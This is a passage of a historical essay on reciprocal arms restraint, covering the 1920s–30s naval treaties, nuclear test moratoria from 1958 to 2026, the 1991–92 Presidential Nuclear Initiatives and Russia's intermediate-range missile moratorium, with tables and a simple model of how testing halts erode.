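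The Japanese navy took the American threat to go on building seriously, despite Congress's reluctance to fund it. During the talks Katō asked senior officers in Tokyo whether he could go below 70 per cent. They replied that a failed conference would bring a more intense race than before, and "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." This reply is the kind of direct evidence from inside the rival's government that is missing for 1963, and it suggests that the Japanese navy feared American shipbuilding capacity, regardless of what Congress would fund that year. Harding had meant them to fear it, and said privately that if sweet talk failed and it came to a race, "the United States is going to go to it".

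The Americans also had the advantage of reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, as Herbert Yardley, who led the codebreakers, revealed in a book in 1931. On 28 November Tokyo authorised its delegates to fall back to 65 per cent and then, if necessary, to 60 per cent with a limit on Pacific defences. Hughes could hold out for 60 knowing that Japan was unlikely to walk away. This intelligence helps to explain why Japan got 60 per cent rather than 65 or 70, but not why Tokyo was willing to go that low.

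Britain and Japan had also been allies since 1902, which gave American planners a reason to want a fleet that could face both. The Four-Power Treaty, which Lodge made public on 10 December, replaced the alliance with a promise by the United States, Britain, Japan and France to consult in a crisis. Hughes had said at the opening of the conference that the talks on the Far East were meant to support arms limitation by removing sources of conflict. Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that consists only of technical limits. The Washington agreements were of the first kind. Germany had also wanted a political understanding before 1914, but Churchill's proposals for a naval holiday dealt only with shipbuilding.

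### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, although Hughes said that it "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. His original plan, which might have come closer to ending the race, would have limited the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan to 270,000, with separate totals for submarines. For warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers, the final treaty limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, and the calibre of its guns, to 8 inches.

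Navies built up to those limits. Costlow, citing Asada, says that Japan led the world in designing heavy cruisers and meant them to stand in for the battleships it could not build. Its heavy cruisers were faster than American ones, carried more guns and could sail further. Destroyers and submarines improved as well. Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927.

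Britain and the United States succeeded in reaching an agreement with Japan in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the halt on building capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited smaller classes of warship.

| Tons allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
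| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan thus got about 60 per cent of the American allowance in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in destroyers and equality in submarines.

France and Italy did not accept these limits, which worried Britain. Article 21 therefore contained an escape clause, a device that AI companies later adopted in their safety policies. If new building by an outside power materially affected one party's security, that party could exceed its limits. It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which class and why, but it alone judged whether the threat was serious enough. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same class, keeping the ratio among the three the same. For example, if Britain had raised its destroyer tonnage by a tenth, to 165,000, Japan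 could have gone up to about 116,000.

When an MP asked whether the clause would count the French and Italian navies together, the minister Philip Snowden replied that it was not aimed "at any special fleet or combination of fleets" (Hansard (1930)). But the clause applied only to building by countries outside the bargain, so it gave no protection against a partner that had come to dislike the bargain, as Japan had.

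### Japan leaves

Many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the ratio. On the day Tokyo agreed to 60 per cent, Katō Kanji, a senior naval officer at the conference, shouted in tears that his war with America had begun. Men who shared his view gained influence in the 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and both treaties' limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

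Japan had left by the agreed procedure, which gave its rivals ample warning, but they made limited use of it. The United States had often built less than the treaties allowed, partly because Congress expected further cuts and did not want to pay for ships it might soon have to scrap. Costlow quotes a historian who concludes that this restraint "failed to induce Japan to reciprocate" and may have tempted the Japanese navy to race.

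Other limits were failing too. Italy laid down two large battleships in 1934 and France answered with one in 1935, according to Naval Gazing (2019). In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in London, which kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship but did not limit total tonnage. The treaty also suspended the building of heavy cruisers until 1943 and had several escape clauses, including one triggered by building in countries that had not signed.

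In February 1938, after reports that Japan was building larger battleships, the three governments asked Tokyo for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused. At the end of March they announced that they would use the escape clause, and in June they agreed to a new limit of 45,000 tons. Navy General Board stresses that the increase was not automatic and took a good deal of diplomacy. Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The three governments did not know its size, so even the higher limit was too low to match it. How well a party can use such a clause to respond to a rival depends on how much it knows about what the rival is building.

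### Whether the American offer changed any plans

Costlow claims that the Washington treaty merely recorded earlier decisions, but he also complains that it kept Britain and the United States from building what they needed in the 1930s. It is hard to see how both can be true. He is more convincing about motive. Katō had given up on the eight-eight fleet before Hughes spoke, and no offer would have persuaded him if he had thought Japan could win.

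But Katō wanted to scrap his plan "when given a chance", and by November 1921 he had not yet had one. The three navies were still building, or had committed money to, 26 new capital ships. Tight budgets would probably have delayed some of these and cancelled others. But Japan probably would not have stopped work on its battleships while fifteen American ones were nearing completion, and Congress probably would not have scrapped those fifteen without getting something in return. This was close to an assurance game. Hughes's offer made it possible for all three to stop at once, and it settled how deeply they would cut and in what proportion. That counts as matching, though only among governments that already wanted a way to stop building.

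The German case supports this reading. Hughes asked Japan to settle for 60 per cent when it wanted 70, and Churchill had in effect asked Germany to settle for about 58 when it wanted 67. The terms were similar, but the architect of the Japanese fleet had concluded that Japan could not afford it, and he led the country's delegation in Washington. In Germany, the fleet's architect could block any agreement, and he and the Kaiser were slow to admit that they had lost the race. Japan showed no such restraint in heavy cruisers, where it could afford to compete and was doing well.

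## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to 2026: whether one side's halt brought the other's

A halt in nuclear testing is easier to reverse than the scrapping of battleships. A government that has kept its devices and test site ready can resume testing within weeks, so a halt is easy to begin and is weak evidence of good intentions. Moscow has stopped first three times since 1958, each time calling on Washington to follow. By 2023 all the major powers had long since stopped testing, and Russia's offer was a promise not to be the first to resume.

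| | First to stop | Its latest tests | Condition | Rival's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Soviet Union, March 1958 | Its largest series so far, just completed | Other powers stop too | US and Britain tested until the end of October, then stopped | Soviet Union resumed, September 1961 |
| 1985–87 | Soviet Union, August 1985 | Ten tests earlier that year | US stops too | US kept testing | Soviet Union resumed, February 1987 |
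| 1991–96 | Soviet Union, October 1991 | One test, a year earlier | One year, with a call for the US to join | Congress imposed a halt, October 1992 | Test-ban treaty opened for signature, September 1996 |
| 2023–26 | Halts already in place | Russia 1990, US 1992, China 1996 | Russia holds back while the US does | US announced unspecified tests | No open test by mid-November 2026 |

### From the Soviet halt to the American one, 1958

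On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed an end to Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet scientists had finished a series only days before, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific. In April Khrushchev told Western leaders that the Soviet Union would consider itself free of the commitment if other nuclear powers refused to stop, according to the newspaper report *End of Nuclear Tests*. The United States went ahead with its series. Khrushchev told *Pravda* that there had been more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July; his answers appear in Arkadev's *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958).

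The Soviet halt still put Eisenhower under great political pressure, as Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American records. On 28 April Dulles asked a group of outside advisers whether they wanted to refine nuclear weapons further "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States". He feared losing allies, as he had in 1955, and now named Japan, West Germany and Britain.

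The East-West conference of experts on detecting secret tests concluded in August that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The next day, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. He would then renew the halt annually if inspection was working and wider arms control was making progress. Khrushchev replied that the pause would be meaningless because a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series of tests. He also declared that Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its pledge.

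All three countries then hurried through their last tests. The United States and Britain stopped when the talks opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union continued until 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation but it would keep to the halt "for the time being". A generous version of tit-for-tat calls for such forgiveness. The last Soviet test came four days before he spoke, so his patience did not cause the Soviet halt, but American retaliation would probably have ended it.

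The Soviet Union's first move helped bring about an American halt, mostly through its effect on allies and public opinion, but Eisenhower had other reasons too. Four days before the Soviet decree, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958, so stopping then would preserve a lead. When Strauss, who had just left the Atomic Energy Commission, protested in August, Eisenhower told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

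### How the laboratories wore the halt down

The negotiators failed to agree on inspection. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara six weeks later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test for twenty months after Eisenhower's statement, although no agreement was in force.

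During the halt, American laboratories developed about 30 nuclear weapons that their scientists were eager to test, according to Time's *The Atom*. The Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing. In 1961, American intelligence agencies assessed how other countries would react if the United States resumed testing first (Office of the Historian, *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests*).

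Instead, the Soviet Union resumed testing first. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists of the decision at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Time's *Russia* reported that the first bomb exploded 49 hours after the public announcement. The Soviet Union then carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton. If Khrushchev's laboratories needed the year he had cited, they began preparing this series in about September 1960, during the Geneva talks.

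A week after the first test, Khrushchev gave his reasons to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. According to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he complained that France had kept testing without a public outcry and that Western inspection was espionage. He also cited the dispute over Germany and said that the Soviet Union had tested less often than the West. Nehru led the neutral countries, so Khrushchev had good reason to blame his rivals.

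The Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an American intelligence estimate from the same day, pointed to a different motive. It found that Soviet technical reasons for testing had grown over time, and that the most urgent was probably work on missile defences. Neutral opinion, which had helped bring the United States into the halt, could not keep the Soviet Union in it. Time reported anger across Africa and Asia, and followers of the philosopher Bertrand Russell held a sit-down protest near the Soviet embassy in London.

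A simple model shows why such a halt weakens with age. Designers keep working, so each year adds to the stock of untested ideas and to what a government would learn from one series of tests. Suppose each year of the halt raises the gain from resuming by b. Going first brings an additional advantage, L, because the rival needs time to respond, but costs c in goodwill. After t years the government will resume if

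bt + L > c, that is, if t > (c − L)/b.

If c is 5, L is 2 and b is 1, the halt lasts three years. If testing gave the laboratories half as much advantage over working without tests, b would fall to 1/2 and the halt would last six years. If instead inspectors gave enough warning to remove the advantage of surprise, L would be zero and the halt would last five years. The figures are invented, but each of these quantities was at issue in the later halts.

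In 1961 the United States was ready enough to test underground within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. Such readiness can also shorten a moratorium, because each side may take the other's precautions as a sign that it plans to resume testing first.

In September 1958, Sakharov proposed that the Soviet Union wait at least a year before testing again. To reduce the need for tests, he wanted Soviet designers to develop weapons that the armed forces could adopt without testing, and to invest in computers and laboratory methods for modelling explosions. Khrushchev rejected the plan, and the tests went ahead within weeks. Laboratories do not always press for tests, however. Moore's study of the British archives, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance to resume testing and no strong lobbying for it by soldiers or atomic scientists.

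### Gorbachev stops alone, 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev's halt began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He first set it to last until the end of the year, then extended it to March 1986, and then until the next American test. The test came on 10 April, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, and Moscow announced that the halt was over. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev restored the halt until August, and later extended it to the end of 1986.

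| Tests | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Soviet Union | 27 | 10 | 0 | 23 |

The Reagan administration never agreed to stop testing, maintaining that a moratorium was against the interests of the United States and its allies. Nothing it said suggests that the slight fall in American tests was a response to Gorbachev. In April 1986 an American official said the Soviet Union had been preparing to resume testing for some time, and Western diplomats thought Gorbachev was trying to influence the public rather than Reagan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*.

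A secret Soviet memorandum supports the diplomats' reading, at least for the end of the halt. In the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), the defence minister and four other senior officials told the Communist Party leadership on 8 December that the halt had been of great political importance even though Washington had refused to join it. They warned that continuing it might harm Soviet security, since the United States had tested 23 times during it. They proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987, to put more pressure on Washington. They also wanted to hold roughly as many tests as before the halt, to keep the goodwill it had earned, and to broadcast the announcement late in the week, when Western news coverage was fullest.

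The same officials proposed returning to the halt at any time if the United States stopped testing, so Moscow may well have meant the offer sincerely while also seeking publicity. Gorbachev had also kept up the halt for almost seventeen months under pressure from his own military, which was longer and harder to sustain than publicity alone would have required. But the White House dismissed the Soviet decision to resume testing as irrelevant to American policy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume*. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

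The halt had more effect outside Reagan's administration. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. American seismologists were soon taking measurements in Kazakhstan, near the Semipalatinsk site. This weakened the argument that Moscow would never accept foreign instruments on its soil, though it was an easy concession while nobody was testing there. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it required the Americans to switch off the instruments during explosions.

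In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Reagan's opponents did not yet have enough votes to overrule him.

### Congress imposes a halt, 1991 to 1993

People in Kazakhstan did much to bring about the next Soviet halt. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive material, and public anger forced the government to close the site. The Soviet Union held only one more test, in the Arctic in October 1990. Von Hippel (2019), a physicist who took part in the American debate, describes these events in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. When Gorbachev announced another year's halt in October 1991, he was giving up much less than in 1985.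 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, extended the halt and again asked the United States to join.

France stopped testing under Mitterrand in 1992, apparently surprising its own military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). President George H. W. Bush still wanted to test. Von Hippel writes that Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced bills for a one-year halt in response to Moscow. The House passed its version 237 to 167 in June 1992, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* records that the halt would have lapsed if any former Soviet republic had tested. In August, the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a nine-month halt despite a veto threat. Seventeen Republicans supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

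Bush reluctantly signed the measure, known as the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, that October as part of a spending bill. After the nine-month halt, it allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability, then banned testing from 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. It also stopped British testing, because Britain had no test site of its own and used the one in Nevada.

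The 1992 American halt is the best evidence that one side's nuclear test halt brought the other's. The American president opposed stopping, but Congress made him stop, on a condition tied to the other side's restraint. The Soviet offer cannot alone explain the result, because a longer Soviet halt had failed to bring an American one in 1986. By 1992 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and with fewer legislators afraid of falling behind, the offer gave them a reason to act.

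Moscow could influence American policy in this way because Congress controlled the money for tests and could defy the president. The Soviet Union of 1985 had no similar body for Washington to appeal to. By the end of the decade, however, public opinion mattered there too, as the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site showed.

### Paying the laboratories not to test

In spring 1993 the American weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests that the law allowed: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, called a meeting to hear the case. Von Hippel attended, as did Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert whose reports had given test-ban supporters in Congress technical answers to the laboratories' arguments. Both doubted that the tests were necessary. The law required a specific safety improvement or reliability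 problem, and the laboratories did not appear to have one that qualified.

Von Hippel remembers the director of Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, telling O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if they were paid as much for not testing as for testing. This led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which used computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions to check that weapons would still work. The White House guaranteed the Energy Department's weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. In the model above, the stewardship programme reduced b by giving scientists another way to learn, and made them less likely to lobby for a resumption. Sakharov had suggested much the same remedy in 1958.

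American spending on nuclear weapons laboratories and production later rose well above its Cold War level, although the operational stockpile had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel attributes only part of the increase to stewardship. Since 1996 the secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year that the United States has no technical need to test.

Clinton announced on 3 July 1993 that he would extend the halt, against the advice of his defence secretary, secretary of state and top military officer. He argued that American tests would lead other countries to resume testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests* reports that Yeltsin promised to refrain from testing as long as the United States and the other nuclear powers did. Clinton also said that if another nation tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress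 to approve them.

China tested on 5 October. Clinton ordered the preparations but did not test. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, had urged restraint because he expected Russia and Britain to resume testing if the United States did. Through an intermediary, he had also asked Hu Side, the head of China's weapons laboratory, not to go ahead. Personal contact between scientists did not prevent the test, but it meant that American officials had an adviser who knew the other side.

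In January 1995 Clinton extended the halt until a test-ban treaty came into force, provided that governments signed one by the end of September 1996. China tested again on 15 May 1995, four days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for such a treaty by 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would hold eight tests, and it carried out six. China held its last test in July 1996.

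The American and Russian halts did not stop China or France from testing, because both wanted to complete a final series before a treaty banned it. The Chinese and French tests did not end the American and Russian halts either, even though Clinton and Yeltsin had both made theirs conditional on what other nuclear powers did. In practice, Washington and Moscow each responded to what the other did. They could also tolerate China catching up a little, since each had carried out many hundreds of tests and China only a few dozen.

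The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans nuclear explosions of any size and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and short-notice inspections, but it comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents doubted that inspectors could catch violations and that the laboratories could maintain the weapons without tests, and the same two doubts had undermined the 1958 halt.

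By then the 1992 law no longer prohibited American tests. The law, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, lifts the prohibition once any foreign state tests after September 1996, and India and Pakistan had tested in 1998. The United States still did not resume testing. As a signatory of the treaty, it also remained obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

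### A promise not to test first, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russian officials said this restored parity with the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. They also said that Russia would keep to its moratorium as long as the United States did not test. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026) notes that some Russian experts were calling for tests to frighten the West into ending its military aid to Ukraine.

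On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin had just announced tests of two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later official statements left Trump's meaning unclear. Within days the energy secretary said the order did not cover nuclear explosions.

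Putin responded by ordering options for resuming tests, while his spokesman said that Russia would keep to the halt unless the United States tested. An ambiguous American announcement thus led Russia to make matching preparations before anyone had tested. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow an American resumption and use it to catch up. Rusten likewise argues that the United States and Russia would lose most from renewed testing because they already have the most data. China could learn more from new tests, but she thinks China is very unlikely to break the halt first.

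Hidden tests pose a harder problem for a pledge not to test first. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and concealing it by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called this a lie. The treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. Inspectors could settle the question only if the treaty were in force.

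Such suspicions have proved false before. Lewis describes mistaken accusations of cheating under the halt, and says American and Russian officials have each suspected the other of small secret tests. A government that wrongly concludes its rival has tested may resume testing while sincerely believing it is keeping its promise not to test first.

Efforts to find out whether a rival has tested can add to the suspicion. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment with ordinary explosives that was meant to improve detection of the kind of test China allegedly carried out. Russia had already questioned similar American experiments in Nevada in 2023 and 2024. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed new tunnels, roads or storage buildings at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites, and all three countries maintain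 programmes that would let them resume testing. Rusten recommends that they allow neutron detectors at their sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

On 24 September 2026, thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, the Russian Foreign Ministry called American statements about preparing tests a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). By then 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it can take effect had not, including the United States, China and Russia. In mid-November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that nuclear testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would respond if it did, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление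 ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

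## Warhead and missile limits without a treaty: whether informal promises lasted

The Soviet halt in nuclear testing in October 1991 was one part of a much larger response to the United States. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush had announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised similar cuts. According to an account in the papers of Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, the Soviet measures went further than the American ones in at least some respects.

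Neither side signed an agreement. These promises and a second round in January 1992 are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They dealt mainly with tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and mines, meant for use on or near a battlefield.

### What the presidents promised

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Destroy all short-range weapons | Destroy all artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads | Also stop producing them |
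| Navy | Take them off ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft; destroy many | Do the same, and put them in central storage | Destroy a third |
| Air defence | No pledge | Store the warheads away from the missiles; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air force | No pledge | No firm pledge | Destroy half, and store the rest if the United States reciprocated |

Bush said he would carry out his tactical cuts whatever Moscow did, and he invited Gorbachev to "go down this road with us". His announcement was therefore closer to Osgood's initiatives than to most conditional offers. It left some room for retreat, since the navy would go without tactical nuclear weapons only in "normal circumstances".

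The steps that depended on a reply mostly concerned long-range missiles. In January 1992 Bush offered to scrap the newest American land-based missile, the Peacekeeper, and cut the warheads on submarines by about a third. In return, the former Soviet republics would have to give up every land-based missile with more than one warhead. This offer led to the START II treaty, which Bush and Yeltsin signed a year later but which never came into force. Yeltsin's condition about air-force weapons was not met, because the United States kept nuclear bombs in Europe.

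### Why both sides hurried

After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, nobody could be sure who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive describes a meeting on 5 September at which Bush's advisers discussed the future of the Soviet Union. They did not yet know that tactical weapons were in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics. A further 3,429 long-range warheads were outside Russia, according to the archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

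Bush announced his cuts 22 days after that meeting, whereas the first START treaty on long-range weapons, which he and Gorbachev had signed in July, had taken nine years to negotiate. A treaty on tactical warheads would probably have been even harder to negotiate, because inspectors would have needed to count small objects inside some of the most secret buildings in either country.

Small groups made the decisions in both capitals. The White House kept even the State Department out until the last moment, according to Susan Koch's 2012 case study, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992*, as cited in Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. This excluded officials who might have wanted to bargain over the terms, but it also meant that the speeches did not define exactly what counted as eliminating a weapon or give Moscow a deadline for doing it.

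In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all the tactical nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992, and they kept the promise even though the Soviet Union dissolved four days after they made it. The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991. Bush reported on the American withdrawals on 2 July 1992 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992), and the United States completed them that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It finished destroying about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles in 2003.

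### Whether Bush's move brought the Soviet one

Gorbachev needed little persuading. Bush's plan took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Sokov and Potter found that Moscow's reasons for accepting closely matched Washington's reasons for acting. The Soviet government had its own reason to bring warheads back from republics that were about to leave the union, so it might well have withdrawn many of them without an American announcement.

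However, Gorbachev promised to destroy warheads as well as withdraw them. The Central Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) calculated that his plan would destroy almost 75 per cent of Moscow's tactical warheads. Safe storage in Russia would have dealt with the danger of losing control of them, so the promise to destroy them is more plausibly a response to Bush, particularly as the weapons Gorbachev named closely matched those in Bush's speech. The agency doubted that Gorbachev could carry out the plan and expected Moscow to ask for American help.

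In December 1991 Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar legislation, which paid for American specialists to work with Russians, Kazakhs and others on securing Soviet weapons. This cooperation let Americans see some of what was happening, but it did not entitle them to count the warheads that Russia destroyed.

### What Russia did with its warheads

In 2007 the Russian general Vladimir Verkhovtsev gave figures for the cuts so far. They can be compared with the promises.

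| Weapons | Promised cut | Cut reported in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | All | No figure; the general restated the commitment to remove them all |
| Air force | Half | 50 per cent |
| Air defence | Half | 60 per cent |
| Navy | A third | 30 per cent, on submarines |

American officials had already begun to doubt that Russia would do everything it had promised. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, raised the matter with reporters in Moscow in 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Debate Tactical Nuclear Arms*. The following year a Russian general told the Americans he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges. Russia's Foreign Ministry denied abandoning the initiatives, saying in 2018 that Russia had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent and still considered the initiatives relevant. In 2020 the United States concluded that Russia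 had moved its warheads into fewer storage sites but was keeping some for army missiles, including the new Iskander.

Outsiders cannot check that percentage because they do not know the starting total. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so a 75 per cent cut would leave between 3,000 and about 5,400. Yet the Arms Control Association put the Russian total at about 1,850 in 2017. Russia may have cut more than it said, or the figures may cover different weapons. Without an agreed starting total or inspectors, a government could not have proved that it had kept its word, even if it had.

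The United States did not respond to the suspected shortfall by rebuilding its own tactical forces. It cut further in 2010 by deciding to retire the nuclear cruise missiles it had taken off submarines and kept in storage. Sokov and Potter write that in 1991 civilians in the Defense Department had insisted on keeping these missiles. American policy has since begun to reverse, and Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

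Russian generals, by contrast, found new uses for tactical weapons as their conventional forces weakened. The chief of the General Staff said in 2008 that these weapons helped to offset NATO's conventional strength in Europe. This may explain why Russia kept its promise to gather warheads at a few guarded sites, which made Russia itself safer, but not its promise to destroy the army's warheads, which it now wanted to keep. In 2023 Russia partly reversed even its withdrawal of warheads to Russian soil. Putin, no longer worried about losing control of them in Belarus, said that Russia had delivered the first tactical warheads there.

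### Russia's missile moratorium, 2019 to 2025

NATO found Putin's 2019 offer not to deploy intermediate-range missiles hard to believe because of a Russian missile called the 9M729. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspections under it ended in 2001. In May 2013 American officials told Russia that it was testing a cruise missile of the banned type. Russian officials claimed for more than four years not to know which missile the Americans meant. When an American official named the missile publicly in November 2017, they acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said that its range was below 500 kilometres.

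In January 2019 Russia held a public display to clear up the matter, but it showed only a launcher and a canister, with no missile. In February Putin said that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States left the treaty on 2 August, and in September Putin wrote to NATO members and other governments asking them to declare a similar moratorium.

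NATO replied that the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The pledge would not have required Russia to remove the missile, because Russia said its range was too short for the pledge to cover. If NATO had accepted, it would have had no missiles of this class while Russia kept several battalions of them, much as Brezhnev's 1982 freeze would have done with the SS-20. The offer also did not show that Russia was sincere, since a government that had secretly deployed the missile could have made it just as easily.

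In October 2020 Putin improved his terms, saying that Russia would keep the 9M729 out of European Russia as long as NATO did not deploy comparable missiles, and proposing mutual inspections. NATO could visit bases in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that the missile was not there. Russians could visit American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland, whose launchers resembled those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Whether those sites could fire Tomahawks was a serious question for Russia, and inspectors could probably have settled it. They would have found it harder to give NATO lasting reassurance about the 9M729, because Russia could bring its mobile launchers back from the east within days.

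NATO did not take up the proposal. But in January 2022, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, the United States offered something similar in a confidential reply that later leaked. It would let Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two missile-defence sites if the United States could inspect two Russian missile bases of its choice. The two governments had come close to agreeing on a form of inspection, but Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, ending any chance of using it.

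The absence of American missiles from Europe and Asia for several years is weak evidence that the moratorium worked. The United States had begun research on such missiles only in late 2017 and had none ready to deploy. In April 2024 it sent a Typhon launcher for them to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July it announced plans to station missiles in Germany from 2026, and Putin warned that Russia would consider itself free of the moratorium if it did so. In November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

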